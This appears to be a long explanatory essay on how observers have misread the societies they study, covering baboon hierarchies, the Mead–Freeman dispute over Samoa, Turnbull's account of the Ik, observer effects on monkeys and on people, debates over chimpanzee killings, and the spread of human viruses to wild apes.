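For five years, Rowell alternated two weeks with the wild baboons and two weeks with captive monkeys in Kampala. No adult male stayed in her troop for the whole study. Other primatologists believed that baboons spent their lives in one group, because none of these researchers had stayed long enough, or knew enough individuals, to notice males leaving. Rowell concluded that the females must be the core of the troop, since the males kept moving. The females were also the ones who had lived there long enough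 to know where to find figs, or water in a drought.

She thought that other researchers had caused much of the rivalry they reported. Observers often threw food to baboons from their vehicles, and DeVore had made a teaching film whose commentary explained the central position of the dominant male. Rowell found that students who watched it with the sound off were more likely to notice somebody throwing peanuts. The adult males caught most of them, so the centre of the troop was wherever the peanuts landed. (Researchers later had a similar argument about whether feeding had made chimpanzees more violent.)

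Her critics reasonably replied that Ishasha was at the edge of a forest, and that baboons with trees nearby may have less need of brave males. But Shirley Strum, another of Washburn's students, went to the Kenyan savanna in 1972 to test the model and also found it wrong. The females had a stable hierarchy based on families, while the males' ranks were short-lived. Males can change rank every six months or less, according to Scientia's *Learning from baboons* (2025).

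When Strum tried to publish this, reviewers insisted that she construct a male hierarchy anyway. She could produce one only by calling a male dominant if he won 51% of his encounters with a rival. Rank by this rule did not predict which males got females or meat. A male losing a fight could put his opponent off by holding an infant or staying close to a female, but he needed time in the troop to build relationships with them. Barbara Smuts, who studied baboons in Kenya and Tanzania, found that females preferred to mate with males who had already been friendly to them, according to Mike Hoolboom's *Barbara Smuts*.

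Rowell overcorrected when she argued that hierarchy existed only where observers had created it. At Amboseli, in Kenya, researchers found clear ranks among baboons they did not feed. A young female there usually ranks above the daughters of females her mother outranks, while a young male's rank depends more on his size, according to the Amboseli Baboon Research Project's *Social lives*. Genetic tests at Amboseli also showed that high-ranking males father more infants.

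Washburn and DeVore erred mainly in their sampling. They could tell only the large males apart, so they could not discover that females had ranks or that males joined and left the group. Jeanne Altmann warned about this bias towards conspicuous animals.

Several of the people who corrected the model were women, and scholars have argued about whether women see animals differently. Despret offers a more practical explanation. Universities rarely gave women posts in the early 1960s, but women could get research grants, so they stayed in the field longer.

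### Mead, Freeman and Samoa

The American anthropologist Margaret Mead reached American Samoa in August 1925, aged 23. *Falsification and Fieldwork in Recent American Anthropology* (1998) recounts that she went to test the psychologist G. Stanley Hall's claim that adolescence is inevitably stressful. She collected data on 25 adolescent girls, mostly on the island of Ta'ū, and recorded over 40% of them as sexually active. In her bestseller *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), she inferred that growing up was easier in Samoa than in the United States, partly because Samoans were relaxed about young people's love affairs.

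Derek Freeman, a New Zealand anthropologist who had lived in Samoa in the 1940s and returned in the 1960s, published a refutation of Mead in 1983, five years after she died. He argued that Samoans valued virginity more highly than Western societies did, and that their adolescents had plenty of troubles. According to Konner's *Review of Freeman on Mead* (2010), other ethnographers had already found and corrected Mead's mistakes, and Freeman summarized their work well and added some useful observations of his own.

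In 1987 a film crew recorded Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, aged 86, saying that she and her friend Fofoa had jokingly told Mead that they spent their nights with boys. Freeman then claimed that the conversation had taken place on 13 March 1926 and that Mead had based her account of Samoan sexuality on it.

The American anthropologist Paul Shankman later obtained the interviews from Freeman's archive. *The “Fateful Hoaxing” of Margaret Mead* (Shankman, 2013) reports that Freeman had published less than one page of more than 140. In the first interview, the interviewer asked whether Mead had ever asked the two women if they had sex with boys, and Fa'apua'a answered "Absolutely not." In 1988 an interviewer asked her Freeman's own question, whether she had told Mead that unmarried girls slept with many young men. She said no, and Freeman left both answers out of what he published.

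The first interviewer was Fofoa's son, a senior official who believed that Mead had insulted his mother. He told Fa'apua'a that Mead had described the two friends as going out all night, every night, which Mead had not written. Fa'apua'a's memory was also unreliable. She described seeing Mead during Mead's 1971 visit to Samoa, but Fa'apua'a was living in Hawaii at the time.

Fa'apua'a would also have been an odd person to ask about sex, because she was a taupou, a ceremonial virgin whose chastity the whole village guarded. Mead knew this and described it in her book. The anthropologist Martin Orans went through Mead's field notes and found no information that came from Fa'apua'a. Mead had other informants on sex, including a young schoolteacher who said he had told her truthfully about his girlfriends.

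The historian Peter Hempenstall, in a comment printed with Shankman's article, agreed that the evidence counted against Freeman but thought Shankman was too confident that there had been no hoax. He suggested that the women might have joked about other girls while denying anything about themselves. He also pointed out that Unasa Leulu Va'a, the Samoan anthropologist who translated the first interview and conducted the other two, believed that Mead had been misled. Shankman replied that Fa'apua'a had denied telling Mead about other girls too. Nobody can rule out that a Samoan once teased Mead, but one joke is unlikely to have outweighed months of notes on 25 girls.

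Leasiolagi Malama Meleisea and Penelope Schoeffel, of the National University of Samoa, offered the most useful diagnosis in a comment on the same article. They thought that Mead's data on what girls did were probably accurate, but that she was wrong to say Samoans accepted it. Samoans had associated a daughter's virginity with her family's honour for well over a century, and preferred not to mention the gap between ideals and behaviour. They thought Freeman was equally wrong to insist that people's behaviour reflected these ideals.

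Malinowski had found a similar gap between values and conduct in the Trobriands, where people condemned breaches of exogamy but quietly committed them. Mead inferred Samoans' values from their conduct, while Freeman inferred their conduct from their values. Both inferences needed evidence about how Samoans reacted when they discovered an affair.

Freeman withheld answers his witness gave that contradicted him, which was a separate and worse failure. He also claimed that the taupou system was intact before, during and after Mead's visit, although he had written in a 1948 thesis that it was "virtually defunct" in Western Samoa.

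### The Ik in a famine

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik, a small ethnic group in the mountains of northeastern Uganda, between 1964 and 1967. He reported that parents abandoned young children to starve and that people snatched food from the elderly, according to Scientific American's *Is a More Generous Society Possible?*. In *The Mountain People* (1972), he called the Ik "the loveless people" and inferred that scarcity had made their culture selfish. The culture repelled him so much that he proposed rounding up the Ik and resettling them around Uganda in groups of about ten, too far from home to return, so that it would disappear.

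Drought and famine struck the Ik in 1965 and 1966, and several children and old people whom Turnbull knew died. The linguist Bernd Heine visited for two months in 1983 and found so little that matched Turnbull's book that he sometimes felt he was among a different people. He also criticised Turnbull's sources. Turnbull had learned the language partly from a neighbouring Diding'a man who, according to Heine's informants, spoke it badly, and three of the six villages he studied had heads who were not Ik.

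The anthropologist Cathryn Townsend began fieldwork there in 2016. She saw households sharing food, water and beer every day, and people gave her garden produce and meat. They had a saying that it is good to share, and they thought sharing was especially important in the dry season, when the granaries ran out. Many believed earth spirits punish people who refuse to share.

Townsend and her colleagues (2020) also tested generosity with the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how to divide some money with an anonymous person who has no say. Each of 120 Ik adults received twenty coins worth 2,000 Ugandan shillings, about a day's wage, and chose how many to give to another member of the community. Thirty played the plain game. Another thirty heard that the recipient was in need, thirty answered questions about the spirits before playing, and thirty did both.

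| Ik players | Average gift | Average in other studies | Range predicted for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain game only | 23.3% | 35.4% (17 studies in a range of societies) | 18.9% to 51.9% |
| All four versions | about 30% | 27.7% (445 results, mostly from Western countries) | 9.7% to 46.0% |

The Ik gave amounts within the normal range, though towards the low end in the plain game. Players who heard about both the needy recipient and the spirits gave significantly more than those in the plain game, but neither message alone made a significant difference.

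These results are weaker than they might look. The predicted ranges are so wide that a fairly stingy people would also fit them, and the most common gift across all the games was nothing. The games were also unusual for the players, since most sharing among the Ik is visible and goes to someone they know. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa share a great deal in daily life but give little in this game. Townsend's daily observations are probably better evidence about Ik values than the game results.

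Neither kind of evidence can show that Turnbull invented what he saw in 1966. Townsend and her colleagues accept that ordinary sharing may have collapsed, but argue that starving people had lost the physical capacity to cooperate. They compare the Ik with the Irish. Some Irish people ate human flesh during the famine of the 1840s, but nobody concluded that Irish culture favours cannibalism. Turnbull mistook what people did in an emergency for what they valued. If he had been right, the Ik would have kept refusing to share when food was available, but they did share it.

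### Seeing too much and seeing too little

Observers can project motives onto the people or animals they watch, or overlook motives that are there. Researchers have long treated anthropomorphism, attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human, as a beginner's mistake. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised scientists not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do.

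In the late 1990s the primatologist Frans de Waal, who later worked on the cucumber and grape experiment, named the opposite error "anthropodenial", the refusal in advance to see humanlike characteristics in other animals. His main argument was evolutionary. If two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes produce the behaviour, since otherwise it would have had to evolve twice.

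De Waal's argument is strongest for chimpanzees and bonobos, our closest relatives, and weaker for distant species. It also requires that the animal's behaviour really is similar to ours. A capuchin that throws away its cucumber looks like an underpaid worker, but the later experiments gave little support to that reading. The argument is a good reason to test for a humanlike motive, but the test is still necessary.

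When Rowell later studied sheep, she asked about friendships and reconciliation, as primatologists did with chimpanzees. Despret reports that the sheep experts who reviewed her work were appalled even by these questions, which they saw as anthropomorphic. They had reason to think sheep were socially simple, since studies had found no lasting bonds. But most of those studies used sheep that researchers had bought for the experiment and that had never met. Rowell kept together a flock with a natural mix of ages and sexes, and put out one more food bowl than there were sheep so that none had to compete. She found lasting friendships, and rams that stopped fighting to rub their heads together.

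The Japanese primatologist Kinji Imanishi and his students began studying wild Japanese macaques in 1948. They recognised the monkeys individually, named them and recorded their family histories. One of them, Masao Kawai, described a method of *kyokan*, or "feeling one" with the monkeys, in which researchers used their attachment to the animals to understand them. Many Western scientists, however, thought that names and sympathy would bias an observer. When Jane Goodall submitted an early paper on chimpanzees, an editor changed "he" and "she" to "it", and she changed them back.

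Because the Japanese researchers knew individual monkeys, they found things that others had missed. By 1958 Syunzo Kawamura had reported that young macaques took their ranks from their mothers, while the model of baboon society still included no lasting ranks for females. On the island of Koshima, researchers watched a young female named Imo start washing sweet potatoes in 1953 and could identify which relatives and playmates copied her.

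Despite their sympathy, the Japanese researchers made mistakes about the setting. They also fed their monkeys, and Junichiro Itani described a troop at one feeding site as a set of rings, with the leading males in the middle among the females and young. Later Japanese researchers did not find such neat rings in troops that nobody fed, and suspected that the food had produced them, much as Rowell suspected DeVore's peanuts. Empathy is a good source of guesses but can't show which are right. Recognizing individual monkeys seems to have been the more valuable part of the Japanese method, because it lets other observers check claims about who did what.

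### Why the errors happened and how they came to light

Observers misread the baboons on Monkey Hill and the Ik mainly because they studied them in abnormal settings, and thrown food contributed to the baboon model. In each case the observers had seen the group only in those conditions, so they had no basis for comparison. A group in a natural setting can also be unrepresentative. In the mid-1980s tuberculosis killed half the males in one troop of savanna baboons, including the most aggressive ones. The troop was still unusually peaceful a decade later, although newcomers had replaced all the surviving males. Someone who studied only that troop, even for ten years, would have misread the species.

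Zuckerman and Washburn both expected males to organise primate society, and Strum's reviewers demanded a male hierarchy even after she had found none in her data. Mead went to Samoa with a question about American adolescence. But Strum also arrived with a theory to test, and she rejected it. A prior theory does less harm if the observer has decided what evidence would count against it and looks for that evidence as carefully as for support.

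Turnbull had too few informants. The problem was worse for Freeman, who based his argument that Mead was hoaxed on one woman's answers to leading questions. Mead had far more informants but still got the norm wrong, because she could not establish what families would tolerate from information about what their girls did.

Researchers who stayed longer with baboons exposed the errors in the baboon model, and others working in the wild exposed the error of Monkey Hill. Both corrections took decades. Restudies of people are harder to interpret because a society can change between visits. Freeman didn't see Samoa until 1940, and Townsend reached the Ik half a century after the famine, so their disagreements with the first accounts could reflect changes in the people rather than observers' errors. Written records help resolve such disagreements. Orans could check the hoax story against Mead's notes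 from the 1920s, and Shankman against interviews that Freeman had deposited in a library.

The people described can also answer back, though they may not be heard. Samoans objected to Mead's portrait of them, but the few who took an interest mostly preferred Freeman's account, which flattered their ideals more but did not describe their behaviour accurately. Outsiders argued even more bitterly about the Yanomami of the Amazon. The Ik have "not yet themselves had much of a chance to talk back", Townsend said in Baylor University's *‘Selfish and Loveless’ Society in Uganda Really Is Not*. Meanwhile, Turnbull's version had reached a bestselling essay collection, a touring play and Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, so anyone who learned about the Ik from print, including a language model, would probably have met it long before the correction.

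## How much does the observer change what is observed?

Rowell blamed thrown peanuts for much of the rivalry that other researchers saw among baboons. But an observer who throws nothing may still change the animals' behaviour by being there. This effect is hard to measure because it means finding out what the animals do when nobody is watching. For decades, primatologists could only note that animals fled from them and threatened them less often as the months went by, and assume that the rest of their behaviour had also returned to normal.

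### Monkeys with and without company

To test the question in their paper's title, *Does watching a monkey change its behaviour?*, Crofoot, Lambert and colleagues (2010) put radio collars on seven white-faced capuchins from four neighbouring groups on Barro Colorado Island, Panama. Seven 40-metre towers picked up the signals. The system estimated each monkey's position every ten minutes and used changes in signal strength to tell whether it was active. Researchers had already been visiting the groups regularly for five months. The team compared each period when they followed a group with the same hours on the nearest day when nobody did.

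| Average for the collared capuchins | Observers following | No observers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6.1 metres a minute | 6.3 metres a minute |
| Time stopped | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| Time active | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| Distance to nearest collared monkey in another group | 730 metres | 675 metres |

None of these differences was statistically significant. If people had been driving the capuchins along, the monkeys should have moved faster and rested less. They did rest slightly less, but they also moved slightly more slowly. Crofoot and colleagues also found no sign that having people nearby made a group bolder towards its neighbours. They pointed out that this was a weak test, because the neighbours were used to people too. Human company should give a group the biggest advantage over neighbours that still fear people.

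The results suggest that observers had little effect on how far or how fast the capuchins travelled, but the tracking equipment could have missed smaller changes. Its position estimates were off by 42 metres on average, while the team counted a monkey as stopped if it moved less than 10 metres in ten minutes. These errors should have been similar with and without observers, but with only seven animals they could still have hidden a modest difference. A collar also can't show whom a monkey grooms or how often it looks around. Crofoot and colleagues cite an earlier study of captive tamarins, in which a person's presence still affected the animals' activity after they had stopped reacting openly.

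Allan, Bailey and Hill (2020), in *Habituation is not neutral or equal*, tested the apparent indifference of wild chacma baboons in South Africa. They walked up to 69 baboons 24 times each and recorded the distances at which each animal looked at them and moved away. The baboon moved aside in all 1,656 approaches, quietly in 1,637 of them. In another 16 it also grimaced or gave a distress call, and in three it flinched first. No baboon barked in alarm or ran for the trees. Allan and colleagues concluded that the baboons saw people as a high-ranking social threat, much as they might see a dominant baboon.

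The baboons clearly noticed the people and gave way to them, but the comparison with a dominant baboon is less certain. In the team's scheme for interpreting responses, moving aside quietly could mean that the baboon saw the person as either a social threat or a minimal one. Observers also don't normally walk straight at the animal they are studying; the macaque researchers in Sulawesi never went within 10 metres of theirs. The experiment shows how a baboon responds when a person takes its place, but it may respond quite differently to a person who sits and observes from a distance.

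The team's other main finding, that some baboons consistently let people come closer than others did, probably matters more for ordinary fieldwork. An animal's identity explained more of this variation than its surroundings did, and whether the person was familiar made little difference. An observer who mostly follows the animals that tolerate her may therefore think the whole group is bolder than it is.

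Animals may also learn from one another to tolerate observers. In *Socially learned habituation to human observers in wild chimpanzees*, Samuni, Mundry and colleagues (2014) described the early work with the Waibira community in Budongo Forest, Uganda. Two young females, Nora and Bahati, had moved there from a neighbouring community where people had watched them since infancy. The other chimpanzees stayed closer to observers when one or both of these females were present. The team thought of testing this only after collecting the data, and the distances depended partly on the observers, who went as near as they could without causing a disturbance. If the explanation is right, researchers can change the behaviour of a community they have never visited, because females who move there bring their tolerance of people and others learn it from them.

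### People as shields

Even if monkeys ignored people, their predators might not. *Human observers impact habituated samango monkeys' perceived landscape of fear* (Nowak, le Roux and colleagues, 2014) cites research at Amboseli by Lynne Isbell and Truman Young, who found that leopards killed vervet monkeys at a higher rate when researchers were away. Biologists call the protection that human presence gives the monkeys the human-shield effect. A researcher who recorded only what she saw would underestimate how dangerous leopards were to the vervets.

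Nowak and colleagues used peanuts to test whether monkeys feel safer around people. They studied two groups of samango monkeys in South Africa, at a site with leopards and other predators where nobody hunted the monkeys. They hung plastic basins in 16 trees at four heights, from 10 centimetres above the ground to 7.5 metres. Each basin held 25 shelled peanuts mixed into four litres of sawdust, so that finding the next peanut took longer as the supply ran down. Late in the afternoon, the team counted the remaining peanuts.

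The method relies on a simple model of when an animal should stop eating. It should leave when

*H* = *C* + *P* + *MOC*

where *H* is the rate at which it is finding food, *C* is the energy it spends searching, *P* is the cost of the risk from predators, and *MOC* is the missed opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever else it could be doing. *H* falls as the basin empties. A frightened monkey has a high *P*, so it gives up early and leaves many peanuts. If a person's presence lowers *P*, the monkey should keep searching for longer and leave fewer.

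Over 20 days, other researchers followed the groups on some days and not on others. Without people, both groups left the most peanuts in the basins near the ground, where a leopard could ambush the monkeys. When people followed them, they left fewer at every height, and in one group the difference between high and low basins disappeared. Anyone who had studied that group only while following it would have concluded that the monkeys were no more afraid near the ground than in the trees.

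The explanation that people keep leopards away is still partly a guess, since Nowak and colleagues measured how much the monkeys ate, not where the leopards went. They also didn't randomize the days they followed the monkeys. But the pattern fits the explanation well, because people walk on the ground and the effect was strongest there. Landowners near the site persecute leopards, so the leopards have good reason to avoid people. Where predators have less reason to fear people, an observer may protect the monkeys less.

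In *Anthropogenic influences on primate antipredator behavior and implications for research and conservation*, LaBarge, Hill and colleagues reviewed 222 studies published between 1977 and 2018 on how primates respond to predators. In 188 of them, about 85%, researchers directly watched animals that tolerated people. Much of what primatologists know about monkeys' fear of predators therefore comes from monkeys that may have felt unusually safe. The proportion of such studies fell over time as researchers made more use of satellite collars, automatic cameras and predators' droppings.

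Observers can also put prey in danger. Nowak and colleagues mention that at Gombe, in Tanzania, red colobus monkeys panicked and fled from people following chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees caught some of the monkeys. Because only the chimpanzees were used to people, the observers unintentionally helped them hunt.

### Bananas and killing at Gombe

The longest argument about observer effects also began at Gombe, where Jane Goodall's team attracted the chimpanzees with bananas. In the 1970s the community split in two. Over four years, males from one side killed all six males and an adult female from the other, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* (2026). Many people had thought chimpanzees were fairly peaceful, and the killings led people to ask whether the researchers had made them violent.

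In *The Egalitarians* (1991), Margaret Power argued that researchers at Gombe and at Mahale, another Tanzanian site, had frustrated the chimpanzees by restricting when they could get the food the researchers provided, and that this had changed the chimpanzees' whole society. According to her critics, she thought the feeding had caused the killings, as well as male dominance, closed groups, defence of territory and the hunting of monkeys.

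Part of her argument was right. The British primatologist Richard Wrangham had reported in 1974 that Gombe's chimpanzees and baboons were more aggressive in the feeding area than when they looked for natural food elsewhere. Anyone who watched them mainly at the feeding area would have overestimated how often they fought. But this doesn't show that the chimpanzees killed their neighbours because of the bananas. To test that, researchers needed to compare Gombe with places where nobody had fed the chimpanzees.

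Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) made this comparison in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts*. (*Pan* is the genus that includes chimpanzees and bonobos.) They combined records from 18 chimpanzee communities, observed for a total of 426 years, and four bonobo communities, observed for a total of 92 years. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which researchers had seen 58, inferred 41 from good evidence and suspected 53. The main analysis used only the 99 killings that were seen or inferred.

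The team considered two explanations for why some communities killed more than others. If people were responsible, killing should be more common where researchers had fed the chimpanzees, where the protected area was small, or where people had disturbed the site more. If killing was an evolved way of removing rivals, it should depend on things like the number of adult males and population density. The team also accounted for whether the chimpanzees were eastern or western, since the two groups may have evolved different tendencies to violence.

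They fitted 16 statistical models with different combinations of these variables. Each model received a weight showing how well the data supported it relative to the others, with all the weights adding up to 1. The best model contained only the number of males and the population density, and had a weight of 0.40. The model with the three measures of human impact had a weight of 0.059. Dividing one by the other gives

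0.40 / 0.059 ≈ 6.8

so the data supported the first model about seven times as strongly as the second. Feeding and disturbance went with slightly less killing, if anything, though neither effect was clear. The Ngogo community in Kibale National Park, Uganda, had the highest rate of killing, although nobody had ever fed it and people had disturbed it relatively little. At Bossou, in Guinea, the site that people had altered most, researchers recorded no killings at all.

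The attacks also fit the idea that chimpanzees kill to remove rivals. Males made up 92% of the attackers, and 62 of the 99 victims came from another community, even though chimpanzees meet outsiders far less often than members of their own community. In the attacks between communities where the team knew the numbers, attackers typically outnumbered defenders eight to one.

In *The evolutionary roots of lethal conflict* (2014), Joan Silk, a primatologist who had not taken part in the study, found the analysis convincing. But the results are less solid than the headline ratio might suggest. The human-impact model was one of five that the team could not confidently exclude. Without Ngogo, which had unusually many males and killings, only population density still had a clear effect. When the team added the suspected killings, only the number of males had a clear effect. The association with feeding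 switched to slightly more killing, but it was still too uncertain to mean much.

### Ferguson's objections

The anthropologist Brian Ferguson is the best-known defender of the human-impact hypothesis. His version is narrower than Power's. In *Born to Live* (2011), he argued that people cause deadly conflict among chimpanzees mainly by making them compete harder for food. He accepts that chimpanzees can kill one another without human influence, but thinks people played a part in most known cases.

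In *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive* (2014), Ferguson criticised the measures of human impact. A large park can still contain a badly disturbed community. The disturbance score combined five factors, including hunting and habitat damage, and Ferguson thought most of them had little to do with violence. Logging can have opposite effects. At Budongo, early logging improved the food supply because more productive trees grew back, while later logging seems only to have harmed it. Population density might also reflect human activity, if people clear the surrounding forest and push chimpanzees closer together.

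He also pointed out that four of the seven communities researchers had fed were towards the upper end of the range for killing. By his count, ten years of observation at Gombe and Ngogo accounted for 59% of all killings of grown chimpanzees by other communities. The remaining 416 years of observation averaged 0.03 such killings a year. He thought a theory of chimpanzee nature had to explain why killing was so rare the rest of the time.

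Wilson and most of his co-authors replied in *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check* (2014), which the journalist John Horgan published on his blog. They agreed that food provided by people can increase competition, but argued that feeding was neither necessary nor sufficient for killing. They had evidence of lethal aggression at seven of the eight sites where nobody had fed the chimpanzees, and two of those sites had the highest rates. At Gombe and Mahale, killings continued long after the feeding ended. Researchers had also fed the bonobos at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, without any recorded killings.

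The team was right that feeding isn't necessary. Ferguson's complaints about the other measures are harder to answer, and the team admitted its disturbance score was imperfect. But he didn't offer a better one that others could apply to every site. He preferred to reconstruct each site's history in detail, which can uncover causes that a score would miss but also gives a researcher wide freedom to find a human disturbance before almost any killing.

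In a second reply, *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are "Adaptive"*, Ferguson disputed the claim that chimpanzees evolved to kill outsiders whenever they can do so at little risk to themselves. He subtracted the number of males that chimpanzees had killed in their own communities from the number they had killed in others. This left a net loss of nine rival males in 426 years, or one every 47 years, which he thought too few to matter for evolution. But his calculation combines communities that had nothing to do with each other, and an infant killed at Budongo doesn't reduce whatever the males at Ngogo gained by killing a neighbour.

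Later research has supported parts of both arguments. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025) found that after the Ngogo chimpanzees killed many of their neighbours and took over land, their females became more fertile and more of their infants survived. This is good evidence that killing can benefit the killers' community, though it doesn't show what triggered the killings. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* (2021) reported that one community at Loango, in Gabon, killed 0.8 outsiders a year, a rate second only to Ngogo's. Nobody had fed these chimpanzees either, but they had only seven or eight adult males and lived at a low density, so the 2014 model would not have predicted so much killing. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) has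 made even the contrast with bonobos less absolute.

The 2014 comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of being watched, because all 18 communities had researchers and there were none without them to compare. Chimpanzees accompanied by people might be bolder when they meet neighbours that are afraid of people, a possibility that Crofoot and colleagues could not properly test. Measures of feeding, park size and disturbance would not capture this effect.

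### The split at Ngogo

In April 2026, the American anthropologist Aaron Sandel and his colleagues described in *Science* how the Ngogo chimpanzee community had split in two and one side had begun killing the other. The case was valuable because critics could blame the only earlier reported split, at Gombe, on the bananas researchers had given the chimpanzees there. *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, published by Sandel's university, UT Austin, reports that the Ngogo chimpanzees "were never given food".

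For two decades, the Ngogo chimpanzees had formed loose clusters whose members mixed freely. According to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'*, Sandel watched a party from the Western cluster approach one from the Central cluster one day in 2015. The two would normally have mingled, but this time the Western chimpanzees went quiet and ran away, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. By 2018 there were two separate groups, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central. Between then and 2024, researchers saw or found physical evidence of lethal attacks by the Western group on seven adult males and 17 infants.

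The dead included former companions of the attackers. In *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*, Dunn (2026) mentions two males, Garrison and Morton, who had been friends before the split. Garrison ended up in the Western group and Morton in the Central one, and members of the Western group killed Morton in 2024. Sandel told Live Science that more attacks followed in 2025 and 2026.

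Sandel suggested several possible causes, including the community's large size, competition for food and mates, and a change of alpha male in 2015. Five adult males and a female had died in 2014, and some of them may have linked the clusters. The New York Times (2026) reported that disease may have killed the males. A respiratory epidemic killed 25 chimpanzees in January 2017. Down To Earth's *When bonds break* reports that one of them was among the last with ties to both sides. GB News' *Deadly 'civil war' erupts in Africa... between CHIMPS* quotes Sandel as saying that this outbreak "probably made the split inevitable, or expedited it slightly". The outbreak can't have started the split, because the clusters were already avoiding each other in 2015.

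The Ngogo killings refute the idea that chimpanzees turn on former companions only if people feed them. They don't rule out every kind of human influence, since apes can catch respiratory infections from people. In *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes*, an interview with Horgan (2025), Ferguson listed feeding, habitat loss, climate change, human diseases and population crashes among the disruptions that lead to intense violence. An epidemic at Ngogo might fit his theory, but with a list that long, it is hard to think of a site that wouldn't. The theory therefore needs a way to predict which disruptions will lead to killing.

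Human company is also less likely to have emboldened the attackers in the Ngogo split. Both groups came from a community that researchers had studied since the 1990s, so neither should have been much more afraid of people than the other. The split is therefore better evidence than a raid on neighbours who were not used to observers.

### People in front of cameras

People know that a researcher has a purpose, and they often have a good idea of what she would like to see. When people change their behaviour because they know they are being studied, psychologists call it the Hawthorne effect, after an American factory where workers seemed to produce more whenever researchers studied them. Later researchers have disputed both the original findings and the size of the effect.

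In *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 studies with 2,586 participants. Across the nine studies they could combine, an average of 15% of participants reported changing their behaviour because of the camera (95% interval 8% to 23%). In other sets of studies, 48% had noticed the camera and 19% had been concerned about it.

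The studies differed so much that 15% is a poor guide to what would happen in any one of them. Herath and colleagues estimated that 96% of the variation between the nine results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. In one study, 80% of the people who noticed the camera changed their behaviour, while in another it was about 10%. The first study measured the change by asking people, and the second by coding what they did on film.

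Asking people whether a camera changed their behaviour is a weak method, because they may not know, or may not want to admit it. Only seven of the 28 studies measured behaviour directly, and they disagreed:

| What the researchers measured | Did the camera seem to change it? |
|---|---|
| Hand hygiene (two studies) | One result each way |
| Time taken to withdraw the instrument in a colonoscopy | Yes |
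| Speed at a search task | Yes |
| Rate of blinking | No |
| Mistakes in putting on protective equipment | No |
| Reactions to the camera among everything people did on film | No |

Seven studies are too few to establish a pattern, but people may plausibly change their behavior most when they know what counts as doing well. Doctors know they should examine the bowel slowly, for example, while few people have any idea how often they should blink. Herath and colleagues also argue that people react most when they know what the researchers hope to find. This makes norms harder to study, because members of a community usually know what it expects of them.

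Cameras may disturb people less than a human observer does. Herath and colleagues cite an estimate that 42% of people change their behaviour when watched directly, but warn that it doesn't come from a proper pooling of studies. The estimate is also based on measured behaviour such as hand hygiene, while the 15% for cameras is based on what people said about themselves, so the gap could be partly due to the difference in method.

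In several studies, participants grew more comfortable with the camera or forgot about it over time. Ethnographers who stay for a year or more rely on a similar effect. Malinowski thought the Trobrianders eventually came to tolerate him as a nuisance because he gave them tobacco. But people, like the capuchins, may still behave differently because of an observer after they have stopped staring at her.

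### Reactions as evidence

Some ethnographers think researchers should not aim to remove observer effects. Torin Monahan and Jill Fisher argued in "Benefits of 'Observer Effects'" (2010) that even when people put on a performance for a researcher, the performance can reveal a great deal about their culture. They also thought close relationships in the field could produce insights a detached observer would miss.

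When Geertz and his wife Hildred arrived in a Balinese village in 1958, people behaved as though they weren't there. About ten days later, police raided an illegal cockfight they were watching, and the couple ran away with everyone else. The next day, villagers crowded round to tease them and act out how they had run. People kept asking why they hadn't shown the police their papers to prove they were foreign visitors. An invisible observer would have seen the cockfight and the raid, but wouldn't have learned how much it mattered to the villagers that two privileged strangers had behaved like ordinary people.

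A performance can also be informative even when it misrepresents everyday life. Suppose a family serves an ethnographer meat every time she visits, and eats beans when she isn't there. She would be wrong to write that they usually eat meat. But she could learn from the meal what they think a guest deserves, and perhaps which hosts their neighbours would call stingy. Mead and Freeman might have disagreed less about Samoa if they had both distinguished what people displayed to others from what they did in private.

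Monahan and Fisher's argument therefore works better for values than for habits. The ethnographer still has to recognise that she is watching a performance, and people don't always perform the same one. Children in a Taiwanese village, for example, gave different answers to different interviewers. To find out about the beans, she has to arrive unannounced, ask the neighbours, or stay until the family can no longer afford the meat.

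Primatologists can use animals' reactions in the same way if they have something to compare them with. Nowak and colleagues learned how much samango monkeys fear the ground by counting the peanuts the monkeys left uneaten with and without people nearby. A researcher who followed the monkeys every day would have had the same observer effect in her data but no way to notice it.

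## What harm has close study done?

The researchers' presence probably didn't harm the samango monkeys that felt safer near them. Apes and other monkeys have caught fatal diseases from people, or lost the fear of humans that protected them from poachers. People who were studied have lost control of their blood samples, secrets and reputations, sometimes to researchers who understood them well.

### Colds that kill chimpanzees

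Researchers began habituating chimpanzees in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire, in 1982. In 1999 all 32 chimpanzees in one community there fell ill with a respiratory disease, and six died. In "Pandemic Human Viruses Cause Decline of Endangered Great Apes" (2008), Sophie Köndgen and her colleagues reported finding two viruses that commonly infect children, human respiratory syncytial virus and human metapneumovirus, in tissue from animals that had died in this and other outbreaks. According to the Max Planck Society's *Great Apes endangered by human viruses*, the strains closely resembled ones then circulating among people as far away as China and Argentina. The chimpanzees had therefore probably caught them recently from people.

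Goldberg (2008), in *Commentary on "Pandemic Human Viruses Cause Decline of Endangered Great Apes"*, called this a "smoking gun". He noted that the die-offs at Taï had also become more severe as researchers watched more intensively. But he wondered why other communities had escaped such die-offs. One in Kibale National Park, Uganda, was still large and healthy, though tourists had been visiting it since the early 1990s.

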